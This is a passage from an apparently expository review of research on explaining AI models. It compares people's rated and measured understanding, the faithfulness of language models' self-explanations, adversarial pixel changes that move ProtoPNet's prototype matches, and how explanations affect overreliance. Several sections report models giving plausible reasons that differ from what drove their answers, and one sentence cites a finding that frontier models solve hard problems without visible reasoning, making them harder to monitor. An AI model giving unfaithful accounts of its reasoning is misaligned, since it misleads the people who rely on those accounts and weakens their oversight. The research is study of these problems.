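The doctors' ratings rose when text was first added to the graphic, but barely changed between the two texts. Each average covers ten answers, from two doctors and five questions, so the final rise of 0.3 could come from three answers that were each one point higher.

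The lay readers' ratings may have risen partly because they learned about medicine from the text. They read, for example, that a high level of one enzyme can be a sign of bile duct problems, possibly from alcohol use, although the model had no information about alcohol. Learning this helps someone understand the disease (the true rule $f$), but not necessarily the model's rule $g$.

Readers can also rate a text as clear when it contains mistakes. While developing their tool, Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes confused the model's average prediction with its prediction for the individual patient. A lay reader would probably have found the text just as clear with this mistake. The team added definitions to the prompt to prevent it.

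### Sentences or highlighted words for fake reviews

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), a study of fake product reviews, found that ratings favoured sentences even more strongly. In interviews, ten people described how they recognise a fake, mentioning excessive detail, a sales pitch, contradictions and a lack of drawbacks. The researchers then wrote these clues into a prompt for ChatGPT 5.0, which classified each review and explained its answer. A second prompt turned the result into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language".

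In one case, the explanation was that the reviewer had called the same product a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. The alternative was a copy of the review with words highlighted by a separate classifier.

The 166 participants saw both explanations side by side for six reviews and rated which was better, from −2 (highlights much better) to 2 (sentences much better).

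| Quality | Average preference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Help with decisions | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

These effects are large, but the first five rows are not five separate findings. The estimated correlation was about 0.99 between understandability and satisfaction, and 0.96 between trust and help with decisions. Naveed and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. The row on decisions also reports a rating, and the study didn't measure whether anyone judged reviews more accurately.

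One statement about understandability was that the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. But Naveed and colleagues had designed the sentences to follow readers' own reasoning and explicitly did not try to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. Participants may have recognised their own way of judging reviews and taken it for the model's. The sentences could still be partly faithful, since the prompt also told ChatGPT to base its classification on the kind of clues readers use, but the researchers didn't test this. ChatGPT also classified all six reviews correctly, so the study didn't test how convincing its sentences are when it is wrong.

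### Explanations with no link to the model

A direct way to test whether people respond to an explanation's content is to give them an explanation with no content. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) did this with songs from the Eurovision Song Contest. The 80 participants read the lyrics of ten old entries, heard 20 seconds of each and guessed whether it had come first or last. They then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers.

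The researchers generated the predictions without an AI. The predictions were right half the time and often contradicted the participant's first answer. Half of the participants also saw an explanation for each prediction. To produce it, the researchers picked a random line of the lyrics, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most and asked it to write the reasons. In one explanation, ChatGPT wrote of "determination and perseverance" in the line and praised the singer's emotive delivery, although the supposed AI had received only text.

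| | Prediction only | Prediction and invented explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disagreements in which people switched to the AI's answer | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| People who switched at least once | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Trust questionnaire, from −2 to 2 | −0.55 | −0.22 |

A few people changed their minds, but no more often with an invented explanation than without one. Those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust but were no more willing to follow the AI. None of these differences was significant, and only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire.

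Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations, 16 called them plausible, some with reservations, and nobody remarked that the AI couldn't have heard the singer, so it would be a mistake to conclude that people saw through the explanations. They may have preferred their own first answer, which they gave before seeing the AI's. The share of people who switched differed by 7.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It also had no group that saw genuine explanations, but Spillner and colleagues plan to add one in later work.

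### What ratings are good for

An explanation can't help people who give up on reading it. Ratings and comments are a quick way to find out why they do, which can't be learned from a test score alone. Some of Naveed and colleagues' participants couldn't follow the highlighted words, and one asked for a short note saying why each was relevant. Others thought the sentences were too long. Lay readers of the liver explanations valued having them in their own language, while the doctors wanted something shorter.

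A text can be easy to follow and still lead to the wrong answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate reasoning that language models had written for medical calculations. Separately, they gave such reasoning to other models, after removing any stated answer. This raised agreement between the models' answers from 25% to as much as 66%, including agreement on wrong answers. Reasoning that people rated highly tended to produce more agreement, but the ratings were less closely linked to accuracy. This comparison covered only four sources of reasoning, so it is suggestive at best. The raters also weren't asked to use the reasoning, because many lacked the expertise to do the calculations.

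### Collecting both measures

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* provides the clearest comparison of ratings with test scores. Participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted line charts. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This share fell to 40% when the explanations were 70% correct and to 37% when they were 55% correct. Participants' accuracy fell more steeply.

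The five ratings in that study correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with accuracy (0.24 at most), so each rating accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in accuracy. Asking more questions about satisfaction or clarity would therefore have added little information about what people could predict.

The grebe classifier uses only the water in a photograph. An invented experiment with it shows why both measures are useful. Three groups study the same examples, rate their understanding from 1 to 5 and then predict the classifier's output for ten altered photographs.

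| What the group studied | Perceived understanding | Correct predictions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 2.8 | 6 |
| Outputs and the words *water, lake, swim* | 3.0 | 9 |
| Outputs and a sentence about the neck, beak and eye | 4.1 | 4 |

If the researchers had only the ratings, they would choose the sentence. Having only the predictions would lead them to reject it, but they wouldn't know that its readers felt sure of a false account. This matters because people who feel sure have little reason to check.

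Participants should first rate their understanding before the test, since a difficult test may change how they feel. A second rating afterwards would show whether the test corrected the first. Explaining one thing can lower people's ratings of how well they understand another, so some participants should take an unrelated test instead. Their ratings would show how much of any fall is a general loss of confidence. Another group could read invented explanations of the same length and style as the real ones. If their ratings were just as high but their predictions were worse, the ratings would reflect the style of the explanations.

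All groups need to answer the same question about the model. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants practised, took a test and then rated statements from 1 to 7, but those who had received no explanations could not rate the explanations. Every group can rate a statement such as "I can predict what this model will do", which is also less ambiguous than "I understand how the model works". *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study with 316 people, reports comprehension accuracy and perceived ease separately for each of two kinds of explanation, so readers can compare the measures directly.

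Researchers need to compare felt and measured understanding between groups as well as between individuals. People who are good at the task may feel more confident and also score higher, which would produce a positive correlation within every group. But an explanation could still raise everyone's rating of their own understanding by a point without changing their scores.

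## How does what a model learns differ from the way people decide?

A model can differ from a person in the features it uses, what it treats as similar, and how its stated reasons relate to its answer. People can still feel that they understand the model because its explanation resembles the reasons they would give. These differences help explain why sensible explanations so often fail to help people predict a model or catch its errors. What people can learn from an explanation also depends on what they already know about the task.

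### Features: whatever lowers the loss

Most training only minimises error, and Lipton points out that a model can reduce error through correlations alone. One of his examples is a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. The pattern was real, because asthma patients received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their risk low.

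Invented figures show why training favours such a pattern. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with aggressive treatment and 20% would die without it. A doctor thinking about the danger of the disease might say 20%. For these patients, a model that predicts 20% has an average loss of

$$-(0.05\ln 0.20+0.95\ln 0.80)\approx 0.29$$

while one that predicts 5% has a loss of about 0.20. Training therefore moves the model towards 5%. Nothing in the loss distinguishes a mild disease from a dangerous one that doctors treat well.

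A person who has to justify a decision usually looks for a cause or a familiar criterion. A doctor wants to know what makes pneumonia more dangerous, and a birdwatcher looks for the marks that distinguish one species from another. Such criteria tend to hold when circumstances change, but a model can learn correlations that may not, such as those between water and grebes or between the word "problems" and positive product reviews.

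*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) gives the example of an animal classifier that works on the developers' own validation images but fails on images from elsewhere. The classifier separates meadows from deserts, whatever animal is in the picture. The developers could not have discovered this from accuracy on their own images, because classifying by background gave the same answers there as classifying by animal.

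What a model learns often differs only partly from the way people decide. The ordinary Waterbirds network classified most photographs correctly even for the combination of bird and background on which it did worst, so it must have used the bird as well as the background. How much a model relies on a convenient correlation depends on how often that correlation holds in the training data, because relying on a pattern that often gives the wrong answer doesn't lower the loss.

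### Similarity: close in the network, different to the eye

A part prototype is informative only if what counts as similar for the network also looks similar to the reader, and vice versa. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether image patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people, and whether it gives high similarity scores to patches that people find similar.

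For the first test, they took a bird photograph that the network classified correctly and a prototype that it matched in a sensible place, such as a head matched to a head. They then searched for a small change to the pixels, $\delta$, that would move the match elsewhere:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \big(\text{average similarity in the new area}-\text{average similarity in the old area}\big),\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le \frac{8}{255}$$

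The condition on the right limits the change in each pixel value to about 3% of the full range. After 40 small steps, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the real head. People couldn't see the difference between the two photographs. The predicted species stayed correct, so checking only the label would not have revealed the problem.

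Such noise would hardly occur by accident, and researchers already knew that similar noise can change a network's predictions. The second test is more realistic. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved their training photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. The same thing could happen if a developer collected pictures of different species from different sources.

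The researchers then gave the trained network compressed and uncompressed copies of the same test photographs from those 100 species. The compressed copies matched the prototypes well, but the match scores were much lower for the uncompressed ones. Accuracy fell too, which suggests that the network had used the compression traces to recognise the species.

Suppose, for example, that the network describes each patch with two numbers, one for compression traces and one for the shape of the wing. The prototype comes from a compressed photograph and has the values (0.9, 0.8). The scores below use ProtoPNet's formula with $\epsilon=0.01$.

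| Patch in the new photograph | Features | $d^2$ | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same wing, compressed | (0.9, 0.7) | 0.01 | 3.92 |
| The same patch, uncompressed | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| A different wing, compressed | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.25 | 1.57 |

The differently shaped wing scores higher than the uncompressed copy of the right one. A user shown the first match would see two similar wings and conclude that their shape produced the score. The rectangle would be in the right place, but it wouldn't show that the compression mattered.

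Hoffmann and colleagues see their results as a reason for caution, but they don't dispute that prototypes can be useful. Training on noisy or altered images made the matches more robust but lowered accuracy. They worry most about medical images. Anyone can see that matching a stomach to a head is wrong, but few people would notice an equally wrong match between two patches of tissue.

### Reasons: learning the justification

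The third gap is between the reasons a model generates and whatever determined its answer. The training sentences record how people justify correct answers, so a model can learn to generate justifications without using them to choose its answer.

Part of what it learns may be a form of words. In e-SNLI, annotators often explained a contradiction with "One cannot X and Y simultaneously", an implication with "X implies Y" and an undecided case with "Just because X, doesn't mean Y". Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, used these templates to search for inputs that would make a model contradict itself:

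1. They took an explanation that the model had generated and turned it into a contradictory one, by deleting "not" or by switching templates. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep".
2. A second network, trained to work backwards, took the premise and the contradictory explanation and wrote a hypothesis that might produce that explanation.
3. They gave the premise and the new hypothesis to the original model and checked whether it generated exactly the contradictory explanation.

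One premise described a man snowboarding in midair. The model generated the explanation that snowboarding is done outside when the hypothesis was that he was outside in the snow. When the hypothesis was only that he was outside, it generated the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside and predicted a contradiction.

From 9,824 test examples, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs, 540 of them distinct. In a sample of 100, the researchers judged 82% of the new hypotheses to be realistic, which leaves about 443 distinct pairs, or 4.5% of the test set. The search required an exact match, so it would have missed contradictions that were worded differently. But three attempts to find contradictions by hand failed, so ordinary users of the model might rarely have seen one.

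Two explanations that contradict each other can both be faithful to the model. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that answers two questions about the same picture and mentions a dog in one explanation but denies there is one in the other. The model may have detected the dog when processing one question and missed it when processing the other. The fault would then lie in how the model processed the picture, not in the explanations.

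The model tested in the snowboarding case was an explain-then-predict design, whose label depends only on the explanation, so the false sentence did lead to the wrong label. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model's stated reasons differ from the ones it used. It is better evidence that a model can produce well-formed reasons while treating the same fact inconsistently across inputs.

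### When a model explains its own answer

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) address the gap more directly in *Mind the Gap*. They asked large language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters to explain their classifications in two ways. An extractive explanation names the most important words or phrases in the input. A counterfactual explanation is a version of the input changed just enough that the model would have given a different answer.

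An example from their earlier paper, *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), shows both. A review said that a film hinted it could be a blast but added, "Alas, these are only hints." Llama 3 8B classified this as negative and named that sentence as the most important phrase. For its counterfactual, it replaced the sentence with one saying that these were more than just hints.

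Researchers can check both kinds of explanation against the model's behaviour. To test an extractive explanation, the earlier study hid the words of the input in steps, starting with the supposedly most important ones. If the explanation is faithful, the label should change early in this order, and late when the least important words are hidden first. A counterfactual is easier to check, because researchers can run the edited text through the model and see whether the label changes.

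The self-explanations in the 2025 study largely agreed with human judgements but didn't fully follow the models' decisions. Some counterfactuals were plausible but invalid, meaning that the edited text might have changed a reader's mind but left the model's label unchanged. Randl and colleagues suggest that an extractive explanation is the model's "guess", based on its training data.

They also found a simple remedy for counterfactuals: generate several candidates with more randomness and keep one that passes the check. If 40% of candidates work and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five works is $1-0.6^5$, or about 92%. An explanation that passes the check is valid however it was produced. On average, this method was 16 times faster than SHAP.

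Larger models do better on this test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models from two families on film reviews and e-SNLI. With each doubling in model size, the share of counterfactuals that changed the model's label rose by 12 percentage points. The larger models also made more of their edits in passages that human annotators had marked as evidence.

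The improvement could mean that larger models rely more on the evidence people use, but part of it may come from better editing and better classification. An edit that turns a good review into a bad one should change the output of any accurate classifier, whichever words its original prediction depended on.

In another condition, the models first had to name the reasons for their prediction and then edit those parts of the text. The edits became smaller and matched the human annotations more closely, but they changed the label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt made the explanations look better without making them more faithful. The prompt would have seemed better in a study that measured only agreement with human annotations.

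Brandl and Eberle (2024) report more favourable evidence in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. They studied four open models and found that the words in the models' self-explanations included faithful subsets, while post-hoc attribution methods tended to emphasise structural and formatting tokens. These results are compatible with those of Randl and colleagues, because a model can name some of the words that mattered and leave out others.

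A model's written reasoning can also leave out much of the work. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The hardest of these are competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models.

### What an explanation can teach someone who knows nothing about the task

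Chen, Feng and colleagues use their three functions (the true rule $f$, the model's rule $g$ and the model error $z$) to derive a limit that applies even to perfectly faithful explanations. They assume that an explanation method computes its output from the model alone, as LIME and SHAP do. They also assume that the model has already given the best prediction it can, so it contains no further information that could improve its answer.

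The argument then goes as follows, for a single input $X$ and a person who reasons perfectly:

1. While the model's output is hidden, the person has to guess it from the input. An explanation adds information about $g$, so it can improve the guess. This is the first theorem.
2. Once the output is visible, the person knows $g(X)$. Only the true answer $f(X)$ and the error $z(X)$ can still be unknown.
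3. A person who already knows the true answer finds the error by comparing the two, so the explanation adds nothing for this input.
4. A person who doesn't know the true answer needs information about $f$. The explanation was computed from $g$, which has already contributed its best prediction. Without any knowledge of the task, the person can do no better than follow the model. This is the second theorem.

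In symbols, the last step relies on the fact that the explanation $E$ tells us nothing more about the true answer $Y$ once the input and the model are given:

$$P(Y\mid X,g,E)=P(Y\mid X,g)$$

It follows that a person without such knowledge can't help the model to a better result than it would reach alone.

Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who can't read any human language and is shown a model that sorts texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that this string of characters makes the model answer "sports". But the alien doesn't learn what sport is, and can't tell when the answer is wrong.

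The alien lacks what the researchers call intuition, meaning any knowledge or belief about the task itself. They describe two ways intuitions can make an explanation useful. First, a reader can judge relevance, or whether the model used the right information. A birdwatcher who saw *water, lake, swim* would doubt the grebe classifier because scenery doesn't determine a species. Second, a reader can judge mechanism, or whether the information affects the prediction in the right direction. Someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely would doubt a model that predicted reoffending because of a person's education.

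Both judgements rely on intuition, which can be wrong. The word "Chicago" helped distinguish fake hotel reviews from real ones in the data the models learned from, even though it seems irrelevant. A reader who rejected every prediction that relied on the word would reject many correct ones.

The theorem also fits the use of explanations in debugging. Developers often know the true answers, so they don't need an explanation of a prediction to see that it is wrong. But the explanation can teach them the model's rule, which they can use to work out where else the model will fail.

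### Removing and contradicting intuitions

To test how much intuitions matter, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to judge from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw a prediction and an explanation that marked either age or education as more important. The researchers made up the predictions and explanations so that they could control how the explanations related to common beliefs.

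One group of 106 people saw the features only as "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of their intuitions. They agreed with 70.64% of the predictions. The other 136 saw the real names and agreed with 54.32%. Chen and colleagues take this significant difference (p < 0.001) as evidence that people rely on a model more when they can't judge its output.

However, the size of the difference depends heavily on the study design. Half of the predictions, such as a low income for someone with a master's degree, contradicted common beliefs about income. People who could read the feature names had a reason to reject those predictions. If most predictions had fitted common beliefs, showing the names could have raised agreement.

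The second part of the analysis covered the 70 people in the named group who said that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. Every profile described either a person in their twenties with a master's degree or a person in their forties who had left education after middle school. The table shows the four combinations for the younger graduate, and the profiles of the older people were the reverse.

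| Prediction for the young graduate | Highlighted feature | Agreement with predictions of this type |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Education | 90.71% |
| High income | Age | 83.57% |
| Low income | Age | 25.00% |
| Low income | Education | 22.14% |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because their predictions are the same. In the second row, the explanation contradicts both beliefs, since it treats age as more important and implies that being young leads to a high income. Agreement fell by about 7 percentage points (p = 0.017). With 70 people and two profiles of each type, that is a drop from 127 agreements out of 140 to 117.

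Agreement was far lower in the last two rows, but this doesn't show that the explanations had any effect, because participants who ignored them would also have rejected a prediction that a graduate had a low income. The prediction mattered much more than the explanation.

The experiment measured agreement, and the invented model had no real errors for people to find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly test their theorems. It shows that people use intuitions when they read an explanation, which is necessary for catching errors but doesn't guarantee that they will catch them.

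### Is an explanation really derived from the model alone?

The second theorem is only as strong as its premises, and even a stated probability puts them under strain. The proof treats the whole model as given, but a reader sees only the label. Suppose that a classifier with 200 species gives its top choice a probability of 30%, and that its probabilities match how often it is right. Someone who knows nothing about birds should then expect the prediction to be wrong, and would be right 70% of the time. The 30% comes from the model alone. (The reader does have to know that the probabilities are accurate, which is a fact about the true answers as well as the model.)

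Auxiliary explanations trained on human-written reasons depart further from the premise. The people who wrote the reasons understood the task and often knew the correct answer, so the reasons contain information about $f$. After training, some of this information ends up in the explanations, including information that the model doesn't use to make its prediction.

An example is the toy network whose label depended on the water and whose sentence depended on the eye. Someone who has seen many of its outputs will notice that "It has a red eye" normally comes with "grebe". For a grebe in front of a forest, the network outputs "sparrow" with "It has a red eye". Even a reader who knows nothing about birds can take this unusual combination as a sign that the prediction may be wrong, as it is here.

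The second theorem doesn't apply here under either reading of $g$. If $g$ is only the part of the network that predicts the label, the explanation isn't derived from $g$ alone, so one premise fails. If $g$ is the whole network, it contains information about the eye that could have improved its prediction, which the other premise rules out.

So the theorem doesn't prove that auxiliary explanations are useless to people without intuitions, but it doesn't follow that they are useful. The information from the human sentences helps readers only if it can conflict with the prediction, and a predict-then-explain generator tends to write a sentence that fits the predicted label. For the grebe in front of the forest, it might describe a small brown bird, and readers would lose the warning.

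A benefit of this kind also would not show that people understood the model. The mismatched sentence helps with $z$ but not $g$, like the highlighted punctuation marks that Jacovi and Goldberg imagine. The benefit comes from a second source of information, and developers might do better to correct the prediction with that information.

Training explanations can also come from the model. In *Investigating Training and Generalization* (2025), researchers used a feature attribution method to construct one-word explanations that were likely to be faithful, then trained language models on them. The models' self-explanations became more faithful on all three classification tasks and in all three styles of explanation. Such training brings the explanation closer to Chen and colleagues' premise and should help readers learn the model's rule, but it gives up the independent information about the task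 that human-written reasons provide.

Chen and colleagues recommend deliberately including information about true answers and errors in explanations. In the hotel-review example, a system could show how accurate it has been when "Chicago" was an important word. This would help even a reader who didn't know why the word mattered.

### People's own reasons are often inaccurate too

One reply to these criticisms is that they set a standard people don't meet. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect.

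Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using common theories about plausible causes rather than by observing their own thinking. Outside observers given a description of a situation tend to offer the same reasons as the people involved. Such explanations are much like the "guess" that Randl and colleagues attribute to language models. But Nisbett and Wilson concentrated on cases where people were mistaken, so we can't tell from their work how often everyday reasons are accurate.

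Comparing models with people suggests that an explanation can be useful without fully describing a model's computation. Lipton observes that people's explanations seem unlikely to reveal how their brains work but can still convey useful information. A colleague can learn which symptoms to check from a doctor's stated reasons, even if those reasons leave out much of what influenced the diagnosis.

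Unfaithful model explanations can do harm even though people also give inaccurate reasons for their decisions. People can often predict one another despite those inaccuracies because they have similar senses, habits and knowledge. A network that identifies birds by the water behind them, or by traces of file compression, may share very little of this with its users. If the annotators' reasons are also inaccurate, a model could imitate them perfectly and still describe neither its own decisions nor the annotators'.

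### Good predictions without a mirrored process

Another view is that an explanation doesn't need to reproduce the steps inside a model as long as it supports good predictions. Mayne and colleagues, who found that a model's explanations of its own answers help other language models predict those answers, hold that faithfulness should mean this kind of usefulness in practice. *From Explainable to Explained AI* similarly defines an explanation as a description in words that predicts the model's output over a stated range of inputs. The explanation can come from any source, but it must be open to criticism and testing.

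"It separates meadows from deserts" meets this definition. Developers can use the sentence to predict which photographs will cause errors, even though it doesn't describe the network's layers. They can test the claim by putting the same animal in both settings.

Evidence from inside a model can also predict its behaviour without describing exactly how the model works. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports experiments on synthetic tasks in which several rules could fit the familiar inputs. Patterns in a model's attention predicted which rule it would follow on unfamiliar inputs, even when the model's computation didn't use those patterns in any straightforward way.

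In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that self-explanations can be highly actionable even when their faithfulness is questionable. They want evaluations to test whether an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act appropriately. Their approach is reasonable if a reader can check the content independently, for example by looking up a fact, but it is riskier when the action depends on how the model works, such as deciding whether to use it in a new hospital.

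The predictive view also depends on which predictions people have to make. On typical Waterbirds photographs, a reader who wrongly believed that a classifier used the bird, when it used only the water, would still predict most of its outputs correctly. The test therefore has to include cases where competing accounts of the classifier lead to different predictions.

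## Which features of an explanation make it useful?

An explanation that lets a person check the model's answer can improve their decision even if it doesn't describe the model. Researchers have varied how easy the answer is to check, whether people can see the source evidence, whether the explanation addresses a mistake people are likely to make, and how it sets out the reasoning. Ease of checking and access to the source evidence are most clearly linked to how often people accept wrong answers.

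### How easily people can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people check whether an answer is correct. Its main example is a maze. If a model says only that a route to the exit exists, a person has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws the route, the person can follow the line and look for places where it crosses a wall. A valid route proves that the model's answer is correct, but an invalid one doesn't prove that there is no route.

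Most explanations in experiments are less conclusive. Fok and Weld imagine a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. The model highlights the praise and wrongly predicts "positive". The highlight may be faithful, but it leaves out the ending. Highlighting works much better for the question of where Albert Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted source settles it. So the same format can be useful for one task and nearly useless for another.

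If people can check answers perfectly, even a poor model can help them. Suppose the model is right with probability $p$, and a person recognises every right answer and solves the remaining problems alone with accuracy $h$. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=p+(1-p)h$$

In Fok and Weld's example, a model that is right on only 10% of images raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%. If the model and the person were each right 80% of the time, the person's accuracy would rise to 96%.

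Fok and Weld applied their argument to 29 published comparisons. They judged that the explanations let people verify the model's answers in five of them, and in all five, people working with the model did better than either did alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three the model's answers and confidence scores were enough to produce the improvement without explanations.

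The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Their classification is also debatable. They counted written reasons for logical-reasoning questions among the explanations that don't let people verify a prediction, but Cohen and colleagues later found a large benefit from such reasons on law-school admission questions.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies with 731 people to test directly how the effort of checking an AI's suggestion affects how much people rely on it. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

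| What the researchers changed | Maze size | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path added to the suggestion | 10 × 10 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path added to the suggestion | 25 × 25 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path added to the suggestion | 50 × 50 | Lower |
| Path in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Higher |
| Path turns blue after crossing a wall | 50 × 50 | 0% |
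| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | 50 × 50 | Lower |

Small mazes were about as easy to solve as the path was to check. In the largest mazes, following a highlighted line took much less work than solving the maze. Participants given written directions had the same information but had to trace the route themselves, and they accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no path.

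Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. If checking always leads to the right exit, it raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 100%. That increase is worth an average of 10 cents per maze when the bonus is 50 cents but only 0.2 cents when the bonus is 1 cent, so few people would have a financial reason to check for the smaller bonus.

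The 0% result for the blue path comes from only 15 people, who would have seen three wrong suggestions each. It is also hard to reproduce outside a maze, because a system that could detect its own error well enough to colour it could withdraw the answer instead.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in more varied material. AI suggestions helped when people found it easier to check them than to doubt their own first answer, for instance when a suggestion narrowed a long text down to one specific hypothesis. This evidence is weaker than the maze experiments because the researchers inferred the pattern from which questions people did well or badly on.

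### Evidence beside the explanation

For factual questions, the closest equivalent of the highlighted path is the text that an answer came from. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, along with a language model's verdict, its certainty and two documents they could open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw a restatement of the verdict and certainty instead of an explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

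| | Explanation of certainty | Explanation of verdict | Restatement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Decisions in which people reported using the evidence | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Decisions in which people reported using the explanation | 59.5% | 61.4% | 34.4% |
| Right verdicts accepted | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |

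People with a real explanation opened fewer documents, but when they described how they had decided, they mentioned the evidence at least as often as the explanation. They turned to the evidence when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. They reported using explanations more often when the verdict was right (55.5% of decisions) than when it was wrong (48.1%). Participants who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less, although both correlations were small (0.26 and −0.29).

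The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people followed the model (p = 0.164). Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence documents made people more critical and kept the explanations from causing overreliance. This is plausible, but all three groups had the documents, so the experiment didn't test what would happen without them.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. Its 162 participants judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw only a language model's explanation.

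| What people could read | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 s | 91% | 26% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 84% | 19% | 83.1% |
| Explanation | 25.4 s | 98% | 60% | 80.8% |

(The two acceptance columns are estimates from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance rate, assuming that exactly 70% of the answers were right.)

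The overall differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.08), but people with explanations missed far more errors. If the AI were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, people with explanations would be more accurate than people with paragraphs (about 92% correct against 84%).

Irons and colleagues probably made the explanations more persuasive than they needed to be by telling participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. They had actually prompted the language model to justify each answer, so participants had reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent check. The harm occurred mainly with answers that required a list or a summary. For short answers such as a location, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

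Evidence also helped in two experiments. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that people who received evidence did better than unassisted people when the model was right, and no differently when it was wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises the other, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Overreliance was lower when answers cited sources, or when a wrong explanation contained visible inconsistencies.

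According to Warren and colleagues, participants in that last experiment clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing a source's name rather than from reading the source. In Warren and colleagues' own study, where the documents opened on the same page and had no named sources, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

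People can also misjudge evidence. When a source was unnamed, some participants in Warren and colleagues' study tried to guess its reliability from its format and language, and especially from whether it contained statistics. They might have found a misleading document with precise figures more convincing than an accurate one without figures.

### Addressing the answer a person would have given

Ordinary explanations give reasons for the model's answer, but they may not show readers who had a different answer in mind what was wrong with it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built explanations that compare the two answers.

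Their participants chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional people. For one of them, Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommended pilates. The ordinary explanation was that pilates suits her fitness, her goals and her preference for indoor group activities. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

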